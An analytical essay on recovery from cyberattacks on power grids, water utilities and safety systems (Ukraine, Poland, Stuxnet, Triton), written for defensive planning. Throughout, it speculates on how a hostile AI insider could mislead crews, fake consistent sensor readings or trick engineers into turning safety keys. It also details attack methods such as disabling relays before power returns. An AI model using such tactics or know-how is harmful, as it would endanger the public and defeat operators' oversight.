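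The companies had no plan for an attack that used their own control system against them. ICS-CERT attributed the quick recovery to the companies' experience of operating their distribution systems manually. It advised other operators to prepare and practise a plan that assumes the control system is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process".

The manual recovery was fast, but the return to normal was not. More than two months later, according to Idaho National Laboratory, the companies were still running the substations by hand and could not operate the breakers remotely. A routine switching job that had taken a dispatcher a few seconds now needed a person at the substation. To keep one person at each of 50 substations around the clock, a company would need

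$$\frac{50 \times 168}{40} = 210$$

people working 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays or sickness. The Ukrainian companies may have managed with far fewer by sending crews only when needed, but then each new fault would have meant waiting for a crew. E-ISAC rates the attack as low in its effect on the national power system and probably high or critical for the companies themselves.

### What an AI system could take away

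The crews needed equipment they could operate on site, enough trained people, transport, communications, undamaged hardware and an end to the attack. An AI system with the same remote access as the attackers could threaten some of these much more easily than others.

An AI attacker could do little to stop someone from operating equipment with a mechanical handle. But utilities sometimes buy equipment whose local controls run on the same software as the remote ones, which removes that protection. An attacker who can change a password on such equipment can lock out a person standing in front of it. Before relying on manual operation, a utility would have to check that each device still works locally when its network connection and software have failed.

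Crews' travel is also hard to stop from a distance, but an AI system could waste their time on the road. Dispatchers decide where to send crews from outage maps, work orders and staff rosters, which are usually on computers. If an intruder falsified the map, crews could spend hours driving to substations that had never lost power. An AI insider that helped plan the restoration could delay crews less visibly by recommending a poor order of visits. Paper maps and a list of priority substations would limit the damage.

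Communication looks like the weakest of the six. Before closing a breaker, a crew needs to know whether the line is damaged or a colleague is working on it. The control room also has to pace the work so that returning demand does not overload the parts of the grid already running. The 2015 attackers interfered with the telephones, and E-ISAC warned that a later attack might disable communication routes more directly. It recommended that utilities set up alternative communications for essential services. An AI system might also imitate a dispatcher's voice and give false instructions, which the 2015 attackers are not known to have tried. Crews could guard against this by confirming each order over a separate radio channel.

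The hardware was undamaged partly because the attackers chose not to damage it. E-ISAC thought future attackers might examine the control and safety settings more closely, and it advised utilities to review their restoration plans for attacks that damage equipment. A crew can close a working breaker in minutes but cannot quickly repair or replace a burnt-out transformer. Sending engineers to a substation also helps less if its protective relays no longer work, which was a danger in the attack on Ukraine's grid a year later.

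An AI system's persistence would matter most if it kept some control after the crews had begun. Suppose that $N$ substations need a visit, that each visit takes $t$ hours including the drive, and that $C$ crews share the work. Suppose also that an attacker manages to reopen a breaker after a crew has left with probability $r$, so that the crew has to go back. On average each substation then needs $1/(1-r)$ visits, and the restoration takes about

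$$T = \frac{N\,t}{C\,(1-r)}.$$

With 50 substations, 45 minutes per visit and 10 crews (all invented numbers), the work takes 3.75 hours if the attacker can't reopen any breakers, 7.5 hours if the attacker reopens half of them, and 37.5 hours if nine in ten. Disconnecting remote control at each substation reduces $r$, the share of breakers reopened, to zero, however capable or patient the attacker is. This is the strongest reason to think the Ukrainian method would also work against an AI intruder.

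Restoring power by hand would work less well against an AI insider that the crews still depended on. Taking SCADA offline would stop the insider's commands to the breakers, but not its influence over rosters, maps or advice given through other systems. It would also leave dispatchers with a poorer view of the grid. A utility that relied on an AI system to interpret grid data might hesitate to disconnect it, and the delay would help the attacker.

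### Hundreds of sites and fewer skilled hands

A larger attack would not automatically defeat manual restoration, because the time needed depends more on the number of substations per available crew than on the total. If 500 substations fail instead of 50 and the number of crews stays at 10, the time in the example rises from 3.75 to 37.5 hours. But 500 substations would normally belong to more companies, with more crews. With 100 crews, the work would again take 3.75 hours.

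That ratio could get much worse in a widespread attack. Utilities that have automated heavily may have fewer field staff for the same number of substations. In the example, a company with three crews would need 12.5 hours. Utilities plan to borrow crews and equipment from their neighbours after a disaster, and E-ISAC recommends similar mutual aid after a cyberattack, but a neighbour that has lost its own substations has none to lend. Several companies may also be waiting for spare parts from the same manufacturer. An AI system that could attack many utilities at once would therefore do more harm by choosing ones that rely on each other for help.

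In a long outage, crews need sleep and the batteries that power a substation's relays and breaker controls run down. After a complete grid collapse, closing breakers at distribution substations restores no power until generators and transmission lines are running again. The Ukrainian crews had a live grid to reconnect to, so the case is evidence about restoring local distribution, not about restarting a collapsed grid (black start).

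Loss of skill is harder to measure. ICS-CERT warned in 2016 that US infrastructure generally relied more on automation than Ukraine's, so US operators would need a more thorough plan. This was the investigators' judgement, and they offered no test of how quickly US crews could restore power by hand. Still, their reasoning is plausible. Remote control saves money by reducing trips to substations, but staff also learn and remember what to do there by making those trips. As experienced staff retire, their replacements may never have switched a substation by hand under pressure.

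An AI system that ran the equipment well could make this worse without doing anything hostile. Staff would step in less often, and managers would have less reason to pay for people who could run the equipment by hand. If the system later turned against its operators, they would be less able to take over manually than when it was installed. Regular practice could slow this decline, and exercises such as the one on Plum Island in New York have given crews some experience of manual work. An operator could also switch off automatic control at one site for a few hours and let its own staff run it, as long as a mistake would not endanger customers.

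### Poland and Britain

On 29 December 2025, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, along with a heat and power plant serving nearly half a million customers. As in Ukraine, the attack on the wind and solar farms destroyed equipment used for remote control. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national cybersecurity response team, says that grid operators lost communication with the farms but that the farms kept generating. The turbines and panels worked without outside instructions, so nobody had to run them by hand. If generation had stopped, a crew would have had to travel to the substations, which are typically unstaffed.

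The attackers also changed passwords and network settings to delay the repair. Part of this attack seems to have run automatically. It worked through the devices at a site in a fixed order, and if it failed on one, it did not try the remaining devices in the same part of the network. A person watching, or a capable AI system, could have skipped the failed device and continued. Defenders should not expect a single protected device to shield the rest again.

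At the large heat and power plant, security software detected and blocked an attempt to wipe the computers, so the attack did not test whether staff could have run the plant manually. A senior minister said the attacks came "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*. CERT Polska, however, says that losing all 30 of the wind and solar farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time. The two statements may be about different parts of the attack. The Record also reports that the attacks were formally attributed to Russia's Federal Security Service in July 2026.

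The attack on a smaller heat and power plant, which supplies about 50,000 residents, is a better test of recovery. What happened there became public only in August 2026. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes how an attacker stopped the controllers of a steam turbine and a water treatment system at about 7:00 a.m. and locked them with a password. Staff began the recovery at about 7:30, resetting the controllers to factory settings and reloading the control programs from backups. The outage was short, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity.

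CERT Polska credits the operators' quick response. The staff restored the automatic controls, whereas the Ukrainian crews had worked without them. Like those crews, they had physical access to equipment that the attacker had locked. They also needed clean backups. The attacker had spent about a week exploring the plant's network, and a more thorough attacker might have looked for the backups and altered them. After the 2015 attack, E-ISAC had recommended that operators keep copies of such files in a protected store.

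The attacker was in the network until about 10:10, so the attack and the recovery overlapped for more than two and a half hours. In CERT Polska's reconstruction, the attacker went on to sabotage other devices, checked the SCADA system, apparently to see the results, and then destroyed evidence. The reconstruction does not include a second attack on the restored controllers. That may reflect the attacker's plan, or the staff may have been lucky. Resetting the controllers erased their logs, so it is harder to be sure what happened. An AI system following the recovery could have noticed that the turbine was about to return to service and tried to stop it again.

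The staff did not know they were under attack. The plant at first blamed the shutdown on contractors who were doing maintenance that day. It reported the event only for information, and CERT Polska needed more than three months to establish what had happened. The mistake may have done little harm, because the same steps could deal with an accident or an attack. If the attacker had persisted, though, the staff would have been restarting equipment with the intruder's connection still open. The attacker had reached the plant from a compromised wind farm through a private mobile network. The Record notes that the industry regards such networks as walled off, so the plant had less physical separation than its operators probably believed.

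*Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days* (Stan, 2026) describes the British plant that went offline after a cyberattack in July 2026 as small. Manual operation evidently did not keep it running, but other generators could make up for the loss, and the owner may have preferred a careful investigation to a quick restart. The length of the outage is therefore weak evidence that staff could not have run the plant by hand. It does suggest that a utility should not count on every small generator returning within hours.

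### American water systems

The 2026 attacks on US water utilities tested manual operation in more places than the Ukrainian attack had. The Hacker News (2026) reports that attackers targeted more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota on 26 and 27 July. Plymouth lost communication with two water towers and several wastewater pumping stations, and staff kept the system running by hand. South St. Paul and Maple Plain also maintained service after the attacks affected their automatic controls, although Maple Plain declared a local emergency.

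The town of Braham did less well. Its treatment plant shut down, and the town asked residents to use as little water as possible. WaterWorld's *Multiple Minnesota water utilities investigate coordinated cyberattack* puts the outage at nearly two hours and dates it to 13 July, about two weeks earlier than other reports. The headline of Stengle and Tucker's *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant* (2026) credits the water tower with saving the town. A full tower can supply customers by gravity while staff work out what is wrong, whether that takes ten minutes or an hour. Power grids have far less stored supply, so crews in Ukraine could shorten an outage but not prevent it.

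Minnesota recovered quickly. By 30 July, no community in the state was still asking residents to change how they used water, according to Michigan Public's *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026). But the attacks had spread, and utilities in at least a dozen states reported incidents to the FBI, according to Water Online's *Water Utilities Seek Resources To Combat Growing Cyberattack Threat*. CISA described attackers locking operators out of their controllers and disconnecting the controllers from the network, much as the attackers in Poland had done. It said the results included boil-water notices and "sustained manual operations".

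So manual operation kept the service running in several towns, but not everywhere, and sometimes with a loss of quality. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) reports flooding and loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes. It found that how much harm occurred depended partly on whether a utility could switch to manual operation. The type of controller and what it was used for also mattered, and the FBI gave no figures that would separate these effects. The evidence is still useful because it compares many utilities under similar attacks, whereas the Ukrainian case involves only three companies, all of which had the skill to operate manually.

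The number of sites did not overwhelm the response, probably because each utility had its own staff nearby. A much larger campaign might overwhelm it. The United States has about 152,000 public water systems, according to CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*, and many are small. An operator who looks after several can run only one by hand at a time. The AI-assisted scripts described in Wastewater Digest's *Federal agencies warn of active cyber threat to Siemens PLCs* could make it easier for attackers to reach many small utilities at once.

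In the Minnesota attacks, screens stopped working or plants shut down, so staff knew that they had to take over. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a more worrying possibility from a US government advisory of 22 July, in which attackers altered the controllers' programs so that systems could become unsafe without alerting anyone. Operators would see normal displays and have no reason to take over. An AI system with an accurate model of the process could keep the false readings consistent across many instruments. Staff can take over in time only if they have some measurement that does not pass through the controller, such as a mechanical pressure gauge or a water sample tested by hand, and check it routinely, even when nobody suspects an attack.

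## Ukraine 2016: disabling protection before power returns

In 2015, crews restoring power in Ukraine could close a breaker soon after reaching it because the equipment behind it still worked. Attackers struck the Ukrainian grid again in 2016, and they may have planned to make closing the breakers dangerous.

On 17 December 2016, part of northern Kyiv lost power for 72 minutes, from 11:53 p.m. to 1:05 a.m. (C4ISRNET, *How a power grid got hacked*, 2017). The outage began at North, a 330-kilovolt transmission substation just outside the city that supplies its distribution network. It cut off 200 megawatts, about a fifth of what the city uses at night. The head of Ukrenergo, the national grid operator, said that engineers switched to manual mode and began restoring power within 30 minutes (IBTimes UK, *Ukraine investigates possible cyberattack on power grid in Kiev*). A month later, Ukrenergo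 confirmed that a cyber attack had caused the outage (Polityuk, Vukmanovic and Jewkes, *Ukraine's power outage was a cyber attack*, 2017).

The attack looked like a weaker repeat of the one in 2015, when some customers waited six hours for power. Recovery was also easier because, according to investigators cited by C4ISRNET, the attackers only switched off the devices that carried commands to the substation, instead of ruining them as they had in 2015.

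### What the malware could do

In June 2017 two security companies published analyses of the malware. ESET, the Slovak company that discovered it, named it Industroyer, and Dragos, a US company that specialises in industrial systems, named it CRASHOVERRIDE. In ESET's report, *Win32/Industroyer*, Cherepanov (2017) considered it very probable that the malware had caused the outage. In *CRASHOVERRIDE*, Dragos expressed high confidence that it had, and linked the attackers to Sandworm, the group Dragos blames for the 2015 attack.

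Human attackers opened the breakers in 2015, but in 2016 the malware sent the commands itself. It could use four standard protocols for controlling substation equipment. It also included a program that erased files and stopped computers from starting, and the attackers had a separate tool for disabling one manufacturer's protective relays. Cherepanov found that a relay hit by this tool would stop responding until someone restarted it by hand.

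One component started the attack on a date the attackers had preset, then launched the file-erasing program after a fixed delay of one or two hours, depending on the version. If that delay began when the breakers opened, the two-hour version would have erased the files after power had returned.

Dragos described two main ways to use the malware. An attacker could keep sending the command to open a breaker, so that it would reopen whenever an operator closed it from the control room. Crews would then travel to the substation, cut its communications and work it manually, and the outage would last a few hours. Or the attacker could open and close breakers repeatedly until automatic protection isolated the substation. If this happened at several sites at once, it might cause a few days of outages. Dragos treated the relay tool as an extra that could spread the disturbance to more lines. It expected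 no outage to last for weeks, and it thought many elements of the Kyiv attack looked like a proof of concept.

### Slowik's reassessment

In 2019 Joe Slowik, a researcher at Dragos, argued that analysts had mistaken the first stage of the attack for the whole attack. In his account, the attackers began by opening the breakers, which caused the outage. They then erased files on the control computers, so operators could not monitor or control the substation remotely. The obvious response was to restore power by hand, which anyone who had followed the 2015 recovery could have predicted.

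The attackers next tried to disable the protective relays. SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage* reports that Slowik thinks they wanted the relays disabled when power returned. Crews would have closed the breakers onto lines and transformers without their protection against excessive current. A surge could then have damaged the equipment, and Slowik estimated that the outage "may have stretched to months or longer". His estimate is much longer than Dragos's 2017 estimate because it includes the time to repair or replace damaged equipment.

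The 2015 sabotage delayed the crews, but each breaker they closed still brought customers back. In Slowik's version of the 2016 attack, the attackers meant the crews to deliver the damaging current themselves by restoring power while the relays were disabled. A quick crew is more dangerous than a slow one because it is less likely to notice the disabled relays. Cutting the substation's communications protects against an attacker who keeps reopening breakers, but it doesn't restart a relay that has already stopped.

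The attackers would still have needed some luck, because a line without a working relay carries electricity normally until a fault or overload occurs. Restoration makes these more likely, since many appliances start at once when power returns and the operators may be working without their usual view of the grid. But it doesn't guarantee a damaging surge. SecurityWeek reports that Slowik doubted whether the plan would have worked, given the other safeguards in a transmission system. For example, important lines often have a second relay, and relays at neighbouring substations may also cut off a fault, though more slowly.

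### Evidence and inference about intent

The relay attack failed. According to SecurityWeek, the attackers had made errors in the tool and reached fewer of the company's control systems than the hundreds they had aimed for. So nobody knows what crews would have faced if every stage had worked.

Investigators have the relay tool, the file-erasing program and the software that operated the breakers, but the purpose of combining them is inferred. Dragos writes of the attackers' "most-likely intention" in its summary of Slowik's paper. The best argument for his reading is that disabling a relay doesn't cut anyone's power, so an attacker who wanted only a blackout didn't need the tool. It might, however, have helped to spread a blackout, as Dragos first suggested.

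Some early observers thought the attackers had held back. Investigators suggested that the attack was "training", C4ISRNET reported. Marina Krotofil, a security researcher who presented early findings from the investigation, thought attackers might prefer limited damage because "max damage attacks are too damaging and cause true political conflict" (*Hackers struck Ukraine researchers say*). Both views came before ESET and Dragos published their analyses of the malware, and the relay tool is evidence against both views. Still, a state might test a destructive tool without being ready to use it widely.

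Another theory is that the attackers also wanted to break equipment, but by opening and closing a breaker rapidly. In *A Tale of Two Industroyers*, Salazar, Castro and colleagues ran the malware against simulated and real substation devices. One of its components opened and closed a breaker 36 times in quick succession, which they suggest might have been meant to damage the breaker or something connected to it. Such damage would not depend on the crews. The paper also notes that the attackers supplied some of the malware's instructions in separate files, which investigators do not have, so nobody can be sure exactly which commands it sent to the breakers that night.

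Slowik's reading seems the most likely of these, since it explains both the relay tool and the effort to blind the control room. It does not explain as well why attackers who had spent months in the network left basic errors in the most ambitious stage. The attackers' intent matters less to operators now than it did in 2019, because the plan has been public since then and a future attacker could adopt it whether or not the 2016 attackers had thought of it.

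### Checking the relays first

Manual restoration is therefore safe only if the crew can confirm that a breaker's protective relay works before they close the breaker. They have to check this without relying on the control room, because an intruder who controls its computers could make a failed relay appear to be working. Dragos warned that the 2016 malware might make open breakers appear closed on operators' screens.

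The simplest check is to look at the relay. Modern relays usually have a status light and a display, so one that has stopped responding, as in the 2016 plan, should be fairly easy to spot. Someone can then restart it and see whether it starts measuring again. This might take ten minutes.

A relay whose settings an attacker has changed is harder to detect, because it may appear normal but fail to respond to dangerous currents. A technician would compare the settings with a trusted copy, then use a portable test set to feed the relay a small current that imitates a fault. The relay should signal its breaker to open, and the technician should see the breaker move. A thorough test could take a couple of hours for each line, including the time to isolate and reconnect the relay. The test also requires a specialist, while many more people can close a breaker.

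The trusted copy has to survive the attack. Salazar and colleagues found that the file-erasing program targeted the files that describe how a substation's devices are set up and work together. Dragos recommended keeping tested backups of relay settings offline. The test equipment also needs protection, because an infected laptop could alter the relay it is supposed to check.

How much longer restoration takes depends on which check the crews use. In the invented example from the 2015 case, 10 crews restored 50 substations in 3.75 hours. A ten-minute inspection at every substation raises that to about 4.6 hours. A two-hour test of one line at each substation raises it to 13.75 hours, and testing more lines would take longer. Crews could save time by fully testing only the relays on the lines they need first and leaving the other lines dead until specialists arrive.

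Whether a long test is worth the wait depends on how likely damage is without it. Suppose that a test delays power by $c$ hours and that damaged equipment would prolong the outage by $D$ hours. If the test reliably prevents the damage, it shortens the expected outage whenever the probability of damage, $p$, satisfies

$$p > \frac{c}{D}.$$

With a two-hour test and a 90-day repair, the threshold is $2/2160$, or roughly 1 in 1,000. If the grid could supply the same customers by another route within two days, the threshold would be $2/48$, or about 4 percent. After a storm, the chance that relays have failed and a damaging surge follows is probably below either figure, so crews are right to hurry. After an attack on the control system, that chance could well be above the threshold, at least for transformers that take months to replace.

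This requires crews to know they may be dealing with an attack, and the staff of the Polish heat and power plant did not know that. A utility could avoid relying on crews to suspect an attack by requiring a relay check whenever several breakers open without an obvious cause and control room operators lose their view of the system at the same time.

Engineers could also build part of the check into the equipment by wiring each breaker so that it cannot close unless its relay signals that it is working. This would stop a hurried crew from energising a line whose relay is dead, but not one whose relay has bad settings. An attacker could then block restoration by disabling relays. A utility would probably accept that risk, since restarting a relay takes minutes and replacing a large transformer can take months, but crews would need a way to override the block if a relay were beyond repair.

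### Mistakes a careful planner might avoid

Current AI models are good at finding errors in code, so the flaws that saved the relays in 2016 offer little reassurance about an AI attacker. Salazar and colleagues also found that one component of the malware ignored every reply from the equipment and carried on even when a device reported an error. An AI system with a live connection could read those replies, detect that a relay was still working and try something else before the crews arrived. It also would not have to guess in advance how long the restoration would take, as the 2016 attackers did.

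Human attackers have already corrected some of their mistakes. In April 2022, Ukrainian operators discovered Industroyer 2, a successor to the 2016 malware, aimed at breakers in what appear to be three substations. Salazar and colleagues found that it followed the rules of its protocol much more closely than the original. The improvement took more than five years, and an AI system might need far less time. But the new version had a narrower purpose, and Salazar and colleagues describe no tool in it for attacking relays. Defenders had also learned from the first attack. *Industroyer2, the ampere strikes back*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), credits research on the original malware with making it possible to counter the new version.

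Testing is harder for an attacker than writing correct code. Cherepanov thought it very unlikely that anyone could have written and tested Industroyer without access to the specialised equipment used at the target. Later experiments support his view. One component worked on a device from one manufacturer but not reliably on those from another, and the same device could respond differently depending on how its owner had set it up. Salazar and colleagues concluded that the attackers had apparently tested the malware only on equipment they knew the victim used. An AI system that had read every manual would still have to find out how a particular utility had configured its relays, and a failed experiment on the live grid might reveal its presence.

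Simulation could partly remove this obstacle. In the same experiments, the malware behaved similarly towards simulated and real devices. But those simulations reproduced how devices answer commands, which is simpler than predicting whether a transformer will burn out when crews reconnect it. The outcome depends on the state of the surrounding grid, the order in which the crews work and any backup protection. An AI insider would have an advantage in predicting it because it could observe the live grid.

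Dragos thought that disabling relays at scale would be very difficult because utilities use many types and configure them differently. But an AI system could reduce the labour of preparing a separate attack for each type. The manufacturer had released a fix for the exploited weakness about 17 months before the 2016 attack. Installing such fixes and using relays from two manufacturers on the most important lines would each leave fewer places where a crew could close a breaker onto unprotected equipment.

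## Stuxnet and Triton: attacks on safety systems

In Kyiv, the attackers first caused a blackout by opening breakers, and the protective relays were a secondary target. Two other attacks directly targeted equipment built only to contain failures. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, and an early variant took over the centrifuges' protection system. Triton, also called Trisis or HatMan, infected the emergency shutdown controllers at a Saudi refinery and petrochemical complex in 2017. Well-resourced human teams planned both attacks.

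### A plant that ran on unreliable centrifuges

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning a uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules collect near the wall. The rotors at Iran's Natanz plant turned 63,000 times a minute and often broke. Langner, a specialist in industrial control, reconstructed the Stuxnet attack in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013). He explains that Iran accepted the breakages because it could build centrifuges faster than they broke.

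The plant connected its centrifuges in cascades of 164, each divided into 15 stages, with gas flowing from stage to stage. One centrifuge crash in a cascade can cause others. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) explains that most of a crashing rotor's energy turns into heat, which sends a pulse of hot gas through the pipes and can wreck neighbouring machines.

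Iran used a cascade protection system to cope with centrifuge failures. Each centrifuge had a vibration sensor and three fast valves. When a rotor began to shake dangerously, the valves closed within milliseconds and isolated that centrifuge, much as a circuit breaker disconnects a faulty line. Staff could replace the centrifuge while the rest of the cascade kept running.

But when several centrifuges in one stage were isolated, the gas had fewer places to go and the pressure rose. Iran therefore gave each stage an exhaust valve that released gas into a dump system when the pressure passed a set limit. Langner calls this a workaround on top of a workaround. Urenco, the European company whose stolen design Iran was using, had run basically the same cascade without any of these valves. Iran could not have kept enriching without them, but an attacker could also use them.

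### Turning the valves against the centrifuges

The early variant of Stuxnet infected the controllers that operated the valves. *Stuxnet 0.5*, an analysis by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues for the security company Symantec, found that this variant was in circulation by November 2007. The variant waited for the cascades to run steadily, which could take about 30 days, and then attacked up to six at a time.

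In each of those cascades, the malware used one layer of the protection system, the isolation valves, to shut off 110 of the 164 centrifuges, although nothing was wrong with them. Gas kept flowing in, so the pressure rose in the remaining 54. The exhaust valves, the other layer, should then have opened, but the malware kept them shut.

Operators would have seen none of this. The malware recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop to both the control room and the plant's control program, so the software alarms did not go off either. According to Symantec, it also blocked any change an operator tried to make to the valves during the attack. The plant's screens marked some valves as under manual control, but Langner points out that "manual" meant clicking a mouse in the control room. Operators could therefore reach the valves only through the infected controllers.

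A 21-second loop is a fairly crude deception, because the same small fluctuations repeat and the readings do not respond when an operator intervenes. An AI system in the same position could generate readings that never repeated and that changed as an operator would expect after each command. This is an inference, but simulation software for training plant operators already does something similar.

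Nobody outside Iran knows how much damage the attack did. The Institute for Science and International Security calculated that it could have destroyed up to 30 centrifuges in a cascade, or about 18 percent of them, if the centrifuges where the gas entered survived. Up to 20 percent of the centrifuges crashed in the plant's early period, which is close to that estimate, but the institute says incompetent operation could also explain the figure.

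Analysts also disagree about how much damage the attackers wanted. The malware monitored the centrifuges and stopped the attack before the pressure rose too far, which Langner takes as deliberate restraint. If the attack had continued, the gas would have solidified and destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once, and Iranian engineers would have found the cause fairly easily. Slow damage looked like the trouble they already had. But in 2009 the attackers switched to a different method, which the institute and McDonald and colleagues see as a sign that the first had not done enough. Both readings could be right, since attackers may begin cautiously and lose patience. Langner's is more worrying for recovery, because staff who are used to a protection system handling frequent failures have little reason to investigate a few more.

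The 2009 version changed the speed of the rotors and left alone the protection system, which the first attack had used to cause damage. If rotors cracked, the system's valves would isolate them as designed, which limited the damage from the second attack.

### Two shutdowns at Petro Rabigh

Petro Rabigh is a large refining and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. Its safety instrumented systems used Schneider Electric's Triconex controllers, which can stop the process automatically. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022), attackers had entered the company's office network by May 2017 through a badly configured firewall. OT Security Notes (2026) estimates that they first got in as early as 2014. From the office network, they reached the computer that engineers used to program the safety controllers.

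On 2 June the attackers' malware accidentally caused one of the controllers to shut the refinery down. Schneider's engineers examined the controller on site and in their laboratory, found nothing very unusual and blamed a mechanical fault. The refinery restarted after seven days, and the attackers then had two more months to test their malware.

At 7:43 p.m. on 4 August, the safety system shut down the plant again. E&E News, which reconstructed the case from documents and interviews, reports that control room staff had noticed nothing wrong on their screens or in the plant. This time the investigators searched more widely and found the malware on at least six controllers. Operations resumed on 14 August. The US government has blamed the attack on a Russian state research institute, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems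 (ICS)* (2022).

The malware could have let the attackers prevent an emergency shutdown, but that alone would not have hurt anyone. ICS-CERT's *HatMan* (2017) explains that a safety system does not run the process, so a plant that is working correctly keeps running even if its safety system is compromised. It becomes dangerous when an attacker also disturbs the process. E&E News reports that the attackers had also breached the plant's control system, and that investigators feared explosions and a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide. No public evidence shows that the attackers had prepared such an attack.

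### Three processors running the same program

Each Triconex controller has three processors that run the same logic and vote on every output. If one disagrees with the other two, the controller takes it out of service, as Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017) describes. This works well against a random memory error, which is unlikely to affect two processors in the same way at the same time.

Voting among three processors does not stop an attacker who can load the same program into all of them. The infected processors produce the same output, so the vote passes. By the common-cause calculation, a fourth or fifth identical processor would add almost no protection. Natanz probably had similar redundancy. Langner thinks Iran used paired controllers there, with one ready to take over from the other, and he found routines in Stuxnet for dealing with such pairs.

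But Idaho National Laboratory reports that the August shutdown at Petro Rabigh began when the program code on the three redundant processors failed a comparison check. The FBI attributes the anomaly to bugs in the malware, so the check would probably have missed a change made without errors.

An AI attacker might make fewer such mistakes. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, a paper from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, predicted that the best hacking groups would have fewer failed attacks if they used machine learning to model a target and simulate the attack first. The Triton case suggests that this is hard, because the attackers caused an unwanted shutdown in August even though an earlier one in June had clearly warned them that something was wrong. As with the Kyiv malware, an AI system would still need the right equipment to test on, or a very faithful simulation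 of it. Even so, the plant's operators were lucky that the attackers made a detectable mistake, and they could not have relied on it.

### A key in the wrong position

Triconex controllers have a physical key switch. When the key is set to "run" or "remote", nobody can load a new program. To allow changes, a person has to go to the controller and turn the key to "program". This is a form of human-only actuation, because an AI system can't turn the key itself.

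Dragos found that the key had been left in the program position while the plant was running. E&E News reports that the attackers could overwrite only the controllers whose keys were in that position. This is good evidence that the lock worked where staff used it, although it comes from one plant and one piece of malware.

The published accounts do not explain why staff left the switches that way, but convenience is a likely reason. ICS-CERT notes that processes change and that safety systems may need reprogramming fairly often, and each change requires a walk to the cabinet. Idaho National Laboratory reports that the controllers raised alarms during the attack, but operators dismissed them because their procedures only required them to acknowledge such alarms once a day.

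The FBI recommends an alarm whenever a key is in the program position, along with regular audits of the keys. Petro Rabigh's experience suggests that the audits matter more. People soon ignore an alarm that sounds every day, but they can easily notice a key missing from its hook at the end of a shift. A plant could also require a second person to confirm that the key is back in the run position before an engineer can close the job.

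Turning the key back does not remove malware already in the controller. Wylie writes in *TRISIS Takeaways* that the key positions can prevent an initial infection but "do nothing to stop the attacker" once the controller is compromised. ICS-CERT found that Triton would accept the attackers' commands whatever the key's position. It also found that the changes to the controller's built-in software existed only in working memory, and that the permanent copy could not be altered. Restarting the controller with the key in the run position would therefore probably have removed those changes, but it would also have stopped the process.

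An attacker can also wait until an engineer turns the key to load a legitimate program. If the engineer's computer is infected, the malware can go in with the program. Something like this happened at Natanz, where Langner concludes that engineers unknowingly infected the controllers. An AI insider that scheduled maintenance would know when engineers were due to turn each key, and could invent a reason for them to turn one. The key restricts when an attacker can change a controller, but somebody still has to check what the engineer is about to load.

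### Failing safe with an intruder inside

The shutdowns at Petro Rabigh left the process in a safe state even though the controllers were infected. Nobody was hurt, and the second shutdown led investigators to the attackers. Designers of safety controllers prefer an unnecessary shutdown to a missed one, so a controller that detects an internal problem stops the process. This rule doesn't require identifying the cause of the problem, so it can protect against attackers as well as faults.

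A fail-safe shutdown works only if the controller detects the problem. If Triton had had no bugs, the controllers would have appeared to work normally until they failed to respond to a real emergency.

The protection system at Natanz was designed to do nearly the opposite, keeping the cascade producing while individual centrifuges failed. Many could fail before anything stopped. This made the plant less sensitive to accidents, but it also removed the kind of interruption that exposed Triton. Operators of a plant that tolerates faults need another way to discover that faults have become too frequent, such as having someone examine broken parts and compare the failure rate with the rate the manufacturer would expect.

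A shutdown exposes an intruder only if somebody investigates it properly. In June the engineers looked for a broken controller, did not find one and restarted the plant anyway. Calling in security investigators after every unexplained shutdown would be expensive, but it would have been worth it here.

After August, the attackers resisted the clean-up. E&E News reports that when the company changed passwords and began sending login codes by text message, the attackers altered phone numbers in its contact lists to capture the codes. Investigators also worried that they had left behind destructive programs that would start once the attackers lost their connection, but E&E News does not report that anyone found one. Later, according to the FBI, the attackers broke into a file server to learn how the plant had responded to the incident. This is unusually direct evidence of human attackers adapting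 to a recovery and then studying it. An AI system could do both much faster, and could use what it learned at one plant against every other plant with the same response plan.

### When the shutdown is the aim

Dragos thought that stopping a plant was the easiest and most likely use of an attack on its safety system. An unnecessary shutdown, counted so far as a success for the defender, may therefore be what the attacker wants. An attacker can make the controllers behave as if conditions were dangerous, or simply leave visible signs of tampering. Operators who no longer trust their safety system will probably stop the plant themselves while they investigate. Causing an explosion takes far more knowledge of the process, and other protections may still prevent it.

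The attackers probably caused the shutdowns at Petro Rabigh by accident. Wylie argues that if they had wanted only a shutdown, they could have caused one by much simpler means. *New Triton malware detected in attacks against a Critical Infrastructure operator*, by Security Affairs, quotes the security company FireEye, which assessed with moderate confidence that the attackers inadvertently shut down the plant while developing a way to cause physical damage.

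Even so, the refinery was shut down for 17 of the 73 days from 2 June to 14 August, or about 23 percent. Idaho National Laboratory puts the revenue lost in the August outage at about $938,000. That seems low for a company that sells more than $9 billion a year, or about $25 million a day, although E&E News says that only part of the complex stopped. An attacker who wanted shutdowns could have caused them more often. If a restart takes seven days and the attacker can force another shutdown after every seven days of operation, the plant is idle half the time even though all its protections work.

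The harm from a shutdown depends on what the plant supplies. Customers of a refinery can usually buy fuel elsewhere for a week. If several power stations shut down safely at once, the grid may lose more generation than it can replace and black out, even though every station's safety system worked as designed. Shutdowns also lead to restarts, which are among the more dangerous periods in a refinery. The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, happened during a start-up.

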